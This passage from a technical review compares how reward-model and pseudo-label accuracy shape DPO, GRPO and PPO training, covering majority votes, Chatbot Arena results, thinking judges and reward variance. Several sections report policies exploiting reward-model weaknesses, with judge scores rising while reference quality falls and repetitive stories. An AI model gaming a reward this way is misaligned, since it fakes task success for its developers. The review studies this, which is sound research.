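With Llama-3, majority-vote labels gave results within 0.4 points of answer-key labels on GSM8K and within 0.6 points on MATH. Both gaps are smaller than the tests' sampling error. With Llama-3.1, majority-vote labels gave results 1.3 points lower on GSM8K and slightly higher on MATH.

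The vote-trained policies had two other advantages, because they also trained on invented problems and their loss used the vote margins as weights. Without the weights, the Llama-3 policies scored 62.6% and 18.7%, which widens the gaps with the key-trained policies to about 1.6 points. But in the first round on GSM8K, which used no invented problems, the vote-trained policy scored 61.0% and the key-trained policy 61.4%.

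Answer-key labels had a clearer advantage when each trained policy answered every problem eight times and submitted its most common answer. Policies trained on these labels led in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 4.5 points. Training on majority-vote labels makes a single answer more like the majority answer. Answer-key labels seem to be better at changing which answer is in the majority.

### Vote share as a measure of confidence

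Votes work well here because answers with a larger share of the votes are usually more accurate. Prasad and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on a set of logic puzzles. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.39 with two solutions per problem to 0.89 with 16.

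On MATH, few problems produce a clear winner in the vote. In the first round, majority voting on Llama-3's solutions kept about 600 of the 6,700 training problems. With an answer key, 2,700 would have been usable, because a problem then needs only one correct and one incorrect solution. Voting therefore lost more than three quarters of the usable problems. About 1,200 invented problems partly made up for the loss in that round.

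Lowering the threshold keeps more problems but makes the labels worse. Prasad and colleagues measured how much more often the chosen response was correct than the rejected one. This difference is the factor $a+b-1$ from the analysis of the first DPO step. Multiplying the number of pairs by the square of this factor gives roughly the equivalent number of clean pairs, shown in the fourth column.

| Votes required (%) | Pairs | $a+b-1$ | Equivalent clean pairs | MATH accuracy after one round (%) |
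|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,700 | 0.18 | 220 | 15.4 |
| 30 | 2,400 | 0.44 | 460 | 16.3 |
| 50 | 1,800 | 0.57 | 580 | 17.4 |
| 70 | 700 | 0.68 | 320 | 14.8 |

The formula correctly gives 50% as the best threshold. It wrongly predicts that the strictest threshold should beat the loosest, perhaps because the few problems left were all easy and similar. Each threshold had only one training run, so this is only modest support for the formula. Still, the most accurate labels produced the worst policy, so a developer shouldn't discard most of the data to make the labels more accurate.

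### Two ways for a majority to be wrong

A majority vote can fail because the policy usually gets the problem wrong, or because it usually gets the problem right but the sample was unlucky. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases for online DPO, calling the first population-majority bias and the second finite-rollout variation (a rollout is one sampled solution).

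Their analysis assumes that a problem has only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one solution is correct, and let $V$ be the probability that a vote among $m$ solutions disagrees with the answer the policy gives most often in the long run. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

$$U=\begin{cases}V & \text{if }\rho>\tfrac12\\ 1-V & \text{if }\rho<\tfrac12\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad V\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

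As $m$ grows, $V$ shrinks towards zero. The vote becomes almost certain to be right if $\rho$ is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if it is below.

Take 15 solutions, each correct with probability 0.6. The vote is wrong when seven or fewer are correct, which has the probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{15}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{15-k}\approx 0.21$$

If each solution is correct with probability 0.4 instead, the vote is wrong 79% of the time. Sampling more solutions lowers the first error rate and raises the second, to about 2% and 98% with 101 solutions. When a problem has only two possible answers, a wrong vote also flips every pair for that problem, so the errors are as correlated as they can be.

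Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, which helps the correct answer win a majority vote. A correct answer with 40% of the votes wins if six wrong answers get 10% each, but loses if one wrong answer gets 45%. Mistakes shared by this many voters become more common on harder problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

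A large majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong, so the weighted loss that Wang and colleagues propose reduces the harm only from close votes.

### When wrong votes do harm

Wrong majority votes often do little damage early in training. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) used GRPO instead of DPO and compared the training steps that majority votes and an answer key would produce from the same solutions. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average steps pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

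The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so its output on each problem is affected mostly by training on the others. In the batches that Wilson and colleagues examined, a problem's own solutions accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on it. Correct labels on different problems pushed the policy in a partly shared direction, while the effects of wrong labels had almost nothing in common and cancelled out. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The first steps of DPO also push the policy towards accepted solutions and away from rejected ones, so the result probably applies to DPO too.

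It does not guarantee a good final policy. In their full training runs, gold labels still produced better majority answers on new problems, as they did for Prasad and colleagues.

Online training carries a larger risk, because the policy being trained also generates the answers used for later votes. Wang and colleagues trained policies directly on test problems without the answers. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 50.7% to 62.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 40.3% to 58.4%. On AIME 2025, where the same two models started at 0.8% and 0.3%, training collapsed with all four methods tested. The Qwen model's votes were nearly always wrong, but its solutions converged until almost all gave the same answer, and its accuracy fell to zero.

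That run had hardly any correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones. The policy also went through the same 30 problems up to 240 times, so errors on individual problems had time to build up. Long training can lower accuracy on easier problems too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority-vote rewards eventually failed for every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised for mathematics. A Llama model's accuracy on MATH fell even as its training reward rose.

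Fixing the votes in advance breaks this loop. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), labels from the starting model's votes kept reinforcement learning stable and performed comparably to continually updated ones. Offline DPO also avoids the loop because its labels are fixed before training, but any wrong majorities in its data remain. Newer methods check for unreliable votes during training, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

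### How much a better reward model could add

In the four comparisons by Prasad and colleagues, replacing a poor reward model with a decent source of labels clearly improved accuracy, but replacing a decent source with a perfect one mostly did not. Replacing labels from the reward model, ArmoRM, with perfect ones raised greedy accuracy by about 14 points in one case and by between 2 and 6 in the others. Replacing majority votes with perfect labels changed it by between −0.3 and 1.3 points, which suggests that even a perfect judge of final answers could have added very little.

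This limit probably doesn't hold for the problems developers most want to use now. GSM8K is easy, and the thresholds removed most of the MATH problems on which Llama-3 was unsure. The starting policies also lacked instruction tuning, so part of their improvement may have come from learning to finish a solution and state its answer clearly, which they could learn even from rough labels. Current models need much harder problems, where wrong majorities are more common, and a proof has no short final answer to vote on.

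Zhou and colleagues tested stronger policies on harder problems, but did not include a run trained on majority-vote labels. They could have taken votes from the four solutions they already had for each problem, or sampled a few more. If majority-vote labels had matched the gains from Libra-MATH's labels, a developer with similar problems would not have needed a 32-billion-parameter judge.

A reward model is worth using when it can reject a wrong answer shared by a large majority of the policy's samples. Its overall accuracy is a poor measure of this ability, because most solutions in a benchmark don't contain the policy's most common mistake. A more useful test would measure how often the judge rejects the policy's most common wrong answer while still accepting the correct one. Many judges may do badly on this test, since Iyengar found that different judges often accept the same wrong answers.

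## Reward accuracy and training results in chat and creative writing

In chat, creative writing and question answering, very inaccurate reward models harm the policies they train, but among reasonably accurate ones, the most accurate often doesn't train the best policy. The strongest evidence that accuracy helps comes from the experiment most similar to DPO on a policy's own solutions. The results of the two studies where higher accuracy seemed to hurt are harder to trust because they used other reward models to grade the trained policies.

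### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used much the same method as Zhou and colleagues, who found that more accurate reward models trained better mathematical policies. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and 8,000 prompts. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses, wrote 7,000 of the prompts. Another 500 came from a test of general knowledge and 500 from MATH. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and nine public reward models scored them. For each reward model, the chosen response was the one it scored highest, and the rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn position in its ranking. The draw was the same for all nine reward models. Since the rejected response is nearly random, the pairs mostly reflect which response the reward model ranked first.

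The nine trained policies then competed on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models, and received 12,190 votes. Frick and colleagues compared the results with each reward model's accuracy on their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE measures how often a reward model agrees with earlier Chatbot Arena voters, and the other measures how often it scores a correct response above an incorrect one on five tests with checkable answers, including MATH.

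| Reward model | Agreement with voters (%) | Accuracy on MATH pairs (%) | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 79 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 71 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 73 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 68 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 71 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 70 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 63 | 1173 |
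| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 70 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 65 | 1172 |

The policy scored 1178 before DPO. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so the top four reward models clearly improved the policy, while the bottom four made no detectable difference. Even the best result, a lead of 38 points, is modest. It means winning about 55% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

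Frick and colleagues report that agreement with voters predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure they tried, and that mathematics was the most predictive of the five tests with checkable answers. Their best measures reached a correlation of about 0.8. The figures in the table give correlations of 0.71 for agreement with voters and 0.75 for accuracy on MATH pairs. Without the two Athene models, these fall to 0.28 and 0.58, and with only seven reward models left, neither can be distinguished from zero.

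Agreement with voters is also a flawed measure of quality. PPE includes a baseline that picks the longer response, and it matched voters' choices 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias, trained the fourth-best policy. On the tests with checkable answers, the baseline averaged 46%, which is worse than guessing. But length and formatting explain little of the difference between the trained policies. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for both, the best policy's lead over the untrained one shrank only from 38 points to 32.

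Some measures that sound similar to accuracy predicted almost nothing about training results. One of these, also in PPE, is whether a reward model's scores for many responses put 20 chat models in the right order of quality. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered them almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but agreed with voters on only 56.6% of individual pairs. This can happen because errors on individual responses average out across many responses. In DPO, both responses in a pair come from the same policy, so knowing which model is generally better doesn't help to choose between them. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the same work, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose reward models for training and rank correlation to choose judges for comparing models.

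A reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompts also predicted the training results better than its average accuracy across categories did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

Scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had topped in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. That correlation may not hold for reward models in general, because Frick and colleagues deliberately chose ones that did well on RewardBench, and among models that all score highly, the remaining differences may be a poor guide to quality. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the old and new versions agree less well for public reward models than for those its own team trained, a pattern that such tuning would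 produce.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence about mathematics is that it never tested the trained policies on the subject. Only one prompt in 16 came from MATH, and a voter may prefer a clear explanation to a correct one. The experiment also did not test thinking judges, since all nine reward models output a number. But it does show that a reward model's accuracy can be a moderately good guide to the result of offline DPO on a policy's own responses.

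### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Policies trained with thinking judges performed best in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that this advantage can disappear in creative writing. They used online DPO, in which the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and a judge chose between them.

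Stories have no answer key, so Raychev and colleagues first built a reference evaluator. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit to predict which one had received more votes, and it was right on 79% of unseen pairs. They then used it to label nearly 22,000 more pairs, on which they trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some judges by ordinary fine-tuning to give only a verdict, and others by GRPO to reason before giving one.

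At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judges. But in seven of eight settings, the policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating when the same evaluator rated their stories.

| Policy size (billion parameters) | Judge size (billion parameters) | Lead of answer-only judge's policy (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
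| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judges lead by an average of 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the sample of comparisons. Each curve comes from a single training run, and ratings could change quickly within a run. In a related experiment with separately fitted ratings, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten training steps, about as much as the average lead here. When each run's five highest ratings are averaged, which should reduce this noise, the answer-only judges still lead in seven settings, by an average of 107 points.

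The most accurate version of a single judge also didn't train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version. The difference in accuracy is small and this is one comparison, so the result could be due to chance. Still, stopping a judge's training at the highest benchmark score may not be the best choice.

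Larger differences in accuracy had larger effects on the policy. Before special training, the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge was right 60.0% of the time, and the policy trained with it reached a peak rating of 542. After training, a judge of the same size was right 83.2% of the time, and its policy peaked at 803. The second policy lost this advantage between steps 320 and 460, when its rating from the reference evaluator, which the judge had learned from, fell from 803 to 501. Over the same steps, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972. The two ratings use separate scales, so only the directions of the changes can be compared.

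All these results depend on the reference evaluator, which is also an answer-only judge, so it may share biases unrelated to writing quality with the smaller answer-only judges. It also learned from stories written by people, so its 79% accuracy may not carry over to stories from a policy optimised to score well with a similar judge. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy had the same opening line. A human reader who saw many of these stories would probably rate them lower than would an evaluator that sees only two at a time.

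Raychev and colleagues checked the result with a different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model. It compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with judges of 4 and 14 billion parameters, each taken at its peak. The policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. Based on the leads in the table, they would have won about 60 if the larger model had agreed with the reference evaluator. The answer-only policies may still be slightly better, but a large part of their lead seems to be specific to the reference evaluator.

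The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It therefore gives little reason to expect answer-only judges to do better in mathematics, where working through a solution helps a judge find mistakes. Raychev and colleagues did not run the comparison on mathematics or code. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples can probably be misleading in those domains too, when the judge must keep labelling the output of a changing policy.

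### Choosing an answer and training a policy

The judges and policies in the creative writing experiment all came from the Qwen3 family. *RewardBench 2* includes reward models and policies with different origins and finds that accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness much better for selecting answers than for training.

The benchmark contains 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the chance that they also appear in the tests used to grade trained policies.

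To test how well reward models select responses, the team sampled 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT to each question in seven tests, including GSM8K and MATH. Each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Accuracy on the benchmark's mathematics questions was an especially good predictor of success on GSM8K, MATH and a programming test. The team had also tried sampling from stronger models, but too many of their 16 responses were correct for the choice of reward model to matter.

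The team then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly samples new responses from the policy and updates it based on their reward scores. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Accuracy on benchmark (%) | Average score when picking the best of 16 | Policy's average after PPO |
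|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| As above, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The most accurate of the 17 reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was also the best at picking answers, but the policy it trained scored 54.5, hardly better than before training. The nine reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and training prompts all raised its score to about 60, even though one of them was right only 49.8% of the time. The difference in lineage is fairly small, since Tülu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model.

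These results may overstate how much lineage matters for mathematics. Only three reward models had a different lineage, and all three were built on the same model. The nine tests covered much more than mathematics. PPO also keeps using the reward model to score new kinds of response, while offline DPO uses it to score only the starting policy's solutions, much like the answer-selection test. When offline DPO pairs the highest-scoring response with another one, it first picks that response just as the test does.

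Frick and colleagues' results weakly suggest that the reward model's lineage matters less in offline DPO. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B comes from the same generation of Llama models as their policy but did not improve it, while InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from another family and improved it by 26 points. Two reward models are too few to settle the question, but these results make it unlikely that a close match in lineage is necessary.

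### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct claim that a reward model can be too accurate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used PPO to train three T5 models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using a dataset with 3,853 training examples. The largest model has about 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

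They trained separate reward models to judge relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and saved versions at different points in training. They then used each version to train policies, and graded the results with three other reward models chosen for their high accuracy.

| Quality judged | Accuracy of reward models used for training (%) | Accuracy of the reward model that graded the policies (%) |
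|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69 | 69.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 64–77 | 77.8 |
| Completeness | 44–70 | 70.9 |

Chen and colleagues report that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies for all three qualities and all three policy sizes. They suggest that the policies overfit to the most accurate reward models. For relevance and factual accuracy, the reward models that trained the best policies also gave higher average rewards than the most accurate ones.

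The table shows that the graders were at most about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models they were meant to assess, and that they were wrong on 22% to 30% of their own test examples. This is a serious problem with the evidence because if a moderately accurate reward model happened to make the same kinds of mistake as the grader, its policy would get a high grade for copying them.

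Chance could also produce the same pattern. If ten saved versions of a reward model trained equally good policies and each policy's grade contained some random error, the most accurate version would produce the highest-graded policy only one time in ten. That policy would usually come from a version somewhere in the middle of the accuracy range. Chen and colleagues present their main results as three-dimensional surfaces without error bars and list a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how much better the best policy was than the one trained by the most accurate reward model.

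They acknowledge that their results cover one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with modern models. The Tülu results in *RewardBench 2* are a partial check, because that team also used PPO with reward models of widely varying accuracy. With a matching lineage and similar prompts, policies stopped improving once accuracy reached about 50%, but did not get clearly worse at higher accuracy. The paradox therefore looks more like a noisy plateau than a real optimum at moderate accuracy.

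Other researchers have found weak links between accuracy and training results without claiming that accuracy does harm. Wen, Lou and colleagues studied the question in a synthetic setting in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which Raychev and colleagues cite as evidence that accuracy can be a poor predictor of training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its rankings correlated with results after PPO at 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences. These coefficients are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. If there were only six, even the highest correlation could easily be due to chance.

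*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that plain accuracy counts all wrong rankings as equally bad, although some do little damage in reinforcement learning and a few even help. It proposes versions of accuracy that account for the harm each error does. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually correlated better than plain accuracy with the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

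### Why the results conflict

| Study | Training method | Range of accuracy (%) | Examples used to measure accuracy | Grader of the final policy | Did higher accuracy go with better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Offline DPO | 57–67 for agreement with voters | Responses from 20 chat models to prompts from the same website as most training prompts | People | Yes, moderately |
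| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO | 60–83 for versions of one thinking judge | Stories written by people | A learned evaluator | For large differences, but not between kinds of judge |
| *RewardBench 2* | PPO | 6–73, with guessing at 25 | Mostly responses from other models to new prompts | Nine standard tests | Only at the low end |
| Chen and colleagues | PPO | 44–77 | The same question-answering dataset as training | Learned evaluators | No |

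Part of the disagreement comes from the range of reward models in each study. Across all 17 PPO runs in *RewardBench 2*, the correlation between reward model accuracy and the policy's score is 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences, it is −0.72, because the most accurate of the remaining reward models are the ones that didn't match the policy. Zhou and colleagues' positive result may also depend on which reward models they included, since some were barely better than chance.

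The training method probably matters as well. Unlike offline DPO, PPO and online DPO let the policy produce new responses that exploit its reward model's weaknesses. This can greatly reduce quality, as it did for the thinking judge's policy that fell from 803 to 501. But it doesn't fully explain the creative writing results, since the answer-only judges' policies were ahead even when Raychev and colleagues compared each run at its peak.

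Accuracy is also a better guide when the benchmark resembles the training data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model scores only the policy's own outputs on the training prompts, so accuracy measured on other prompts and other models' outputs may be misleading. Frick and colleagues' benchmark was close to the best case, because most of their training prompts came from the same collection as its human votes, and the final votes came from the same website. By contrast, Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on stories by Reddit users and then applied the judges to stories by small language models, which soon began to repeat themselves. In mathematics, a developer can make the match much closer by sampling the policy's solutions to a few hundred problems with known answers and measuring the reward model's accuracy on those solutions.

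The choice of grader could explain the most surprising results, in which more accurate reward models trained worse policies. Both studies that found this relied on learned evaluators with accuracies between about 70% and 79%, and in one of them a different evaluator did not confirm most of the difference. Frick and colleagues used human graders and *RewardBench 2* used standard tests, and neither study found that higher accuracy did harm when the reward model suited the policy. Zhou and colleagues graded their policies by comparing final answers with a key, so a grader that shares the judges' preferences cannot explain their positive result.

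## Why the kind of error matters as well as its rate

Two reward models with the same accuracy can train policies of quite different quality. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores good and bad responses, which responses it gets wrong, whether its mistakes follow a pattern, or how well it judges responses from a policy that has changed since the test, all of which can affect training. But most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, and the distance between scores hardly matters in DPO.

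### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that, under policy-gradient methods, a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. These reinforcement learning algorithms, which include PPO and GRPO, make a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. If all the likely responses get almost the same reward, each update changes the policy very little.

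The paper measures this spread by the reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and two independent responses $y$ and $y'$ from the policy, it equals

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Of the four solutions about James's letters, A and B are correct and C and D are not. Suppose the policy writes each a quarter of the time. One reward model gives A and B 0.51 and C and D 0.49. It ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one, but the variance of its rewards is only 0.0001. Another gives A 0.9, B 0.3, C 0.4 and D 0.1. It wrongly ranks C above B, so its pairwise accuracy is 75%, but the variance of its rewards is 0.087.

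According to the paper's first theorem, the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\operatorname{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Other things being equal, this minimum is about 9.5 times as long for the perfectly accurate reward model as for the other. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly later. The theorem covers both the true reward and the reward model's scores.

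A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. For example, a reward model that scores the best response far above the rest and ranks all the others in reverse has very low accuracy but still directs the policy towards the best response. In experiments with policies of up to 8 billion parameters, a reward model with high variance sometimes worked better than the ground-truth reward. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may train another slowly.

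None of this carries over directly to DPO with hard labels, because the loss does not use the scores themselves. Moving the scores closer together lowers their variance but leaves the training unchanged, as long as the reward model still selects the same pairs and prefers the same response in each. In the example, there is therefore no reason to expect the reward model that ranks C above B to be better for DPO.

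Low variance can still leave DPO with less data. If a judge scores each solution 1 or 0 and accepts a share $q$ of them, its reward variance is $q(1-q)$. The number of pairs depends on the same quantity, so a judge that accepts nearly everything has low variance and produces few pairs. A thinking judge may also reverse the order of very close scores if it reasons through the same solutions again, but an accuracy test would already count such reversals as errors. These conclusions follow from the DPO loss, but nobody seems to have tested them by training DPO policies with reward models of equal accuracy and different variance.

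In practice, accuracy and variance often fall together. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on open-ended questions, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% and score variances of 0.194, 0.116 and 0.067. They used each one to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy by reinforcement learning. The policy from the best reward model had a net lead of 4 percentage points over the policy from the middle one, or only eight of the 200 test questions, and a lead of 25 points over the policy from the worst. The worst reward model's lower variance would lengthen the theorem's minimum training time by a factor of only 1.4. The true delay could be longer, because the theorem gives a lower limit, but the extra wrong labels probably explain much of the 25-point gap, and they would harm DPO too.

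### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* asks which mistakes a policy-gradient method notices. In its simplest case, training on one response has no side effects on the others, and each response has a logit $z_y$, the number that the policy converts into a probability. With exact gradients, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

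where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the response, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward.

Two kinds of error are mostly harmless. If a poor response gets a wrong reward that is still below average, training still makes the response less likely. A wrong reward also has almost no effect if $\pi(y)$, the probability that the policy writes the response, is close to zero.

The most familiar harmful error is a high reward for a bad response, which the policy then learns to give. But a middling reward for a bad response can also do harm if the response is common, because the policy can then take a long time to find a better one. For the same reason, wrongly giving a decent response a low score can speed up learning when that response is much more common than the best one.

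The paper demonstrates this with a best response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and bad ones worth −1. The table assumes one of each and lists their starting probabilities. Its last two columns give the rate at which each log-probability changes at the start of training.

| Response | Starting probability (%) | True reward | Change with true rewards | Change if the mediocre response also gets −1 |
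|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Mediocre | 60 | 0.8 | +0.34 | −0.002 |
| Bad | 39 | −1 | −0.51 | +0.002 |

With the true rewards, the best response becomes less likely at first, because the mediocre one is so common that it gains nearly all the probability the bad one loses, whereas with the wrong reward the best response gains from the start. In the paper's simulations, policies trained on the true rewards concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there. The stall lasted longer when the best response was less likely at the start, and it can be arbitrarily long.

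In mathematics, a final answer is either right or wrong, so it is less clear what a mediocre response would be. One candidate is a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Rejecting such a solution counts as an error when the judge is checked against the answer key, but it might help the policy. In the paper's own practical example, each response must satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other, a small Qwen model that earned half a point for each sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding the model only for satisfying both constraints could teach it to satisfy both.

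The effect probably occurs in DPO too, but more weakly. If the pairs come from the starting policy, a common response appears in many of them, and the first step pushes each response up by its wins minus its losses. With the probabilities in the table, the best response again becomes less likely at first. But in offline DPO, the pairs in which it beats the mediocre response stay in the data, and their weight grows as the policy misranks them. Long enough training should therefore end the stall, provided the sampling produced such pairs. In policy-gradient training, by contrast, the best response appears less and less often. This comparison follows from the two update rules, and apparently no experiment has tested it.

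The paper's harm-aware version of accuracy forgives some of the benign errors. Each test example has a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y_k^-$, and $\bar V$ is the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's responses to that prompt. The reward model passes the example if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V\}$$

Suppose the average score is 0.5, the preferred response scores 0.2 and the worse one scores 0.3. This counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version, because training would make both responses less likely. If the worse response scored 0.7 instead, it would count as an error under both measures.

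The researchers tested the new measure by training four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The measure usually correlated better with the improvement in the policy than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The main tests used a learned reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward, and ArmoRM did poorly on Libra Bench. The results were similar when a GPT model judged the policies instead.

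The measure also doesn't count a mistake that matters in DPO. Suppose the preferred response in the first example is a correct solution and the judge accepts only scores above 0.5. The correct solution then becomes the rejected response in a pair, and the policy learns to avoid it. Ranking errors are certain to be harmless in DPO only when they are between responses that are never paired with each other. For instance, if the highest-scoring solution is always paired with the lowest-scoring one, the order of the solutions in between makes no difference.

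### Random errors and J

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error also depends on something else in the problem or the response, such as its format. A policy can learn to produce or avoid the features that lead to systematic errors, but random errors have no such features.

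For random errors, a single number, Youden's index, settles the direction of learning:

$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}$$

Suppose a judge accepts a share $t$ of correct solutions and a share $f$ of incorrect ones. The difference $t-f$ is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that accepts both at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts incorrect solutions more often.

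Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ does in GRPO. Each response earns a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO subtracts the average of the group and divides by its standard deviation. Correct solutions earn $t$ on average and incorrect ones earn $f$, so the average gap between them after this step is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

When half of the solutions are correct, the gap is 2 for a perfect judge, 1.29 for Libra-MATH and 0.77 for GPT-4.1. If $J$ is positive, the share of incorrect solutions shrinks towards zero. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, incorrect solutions come to dominate. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as $J$ is positive and the policy sometimes produces a correct solution. The average first step in DPO also changes direction when $J$ is zero, which is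 when $t=f$.

Their experiments on Python programming confirmed that the direction of learning changes at $J=0$, but the final scores did depend on the errors. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that the score was 20.8 without noise. With $J$ at 0.3, it was 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. Training lasted only two passes through the data, so the slower policies may not have had time to catch up.

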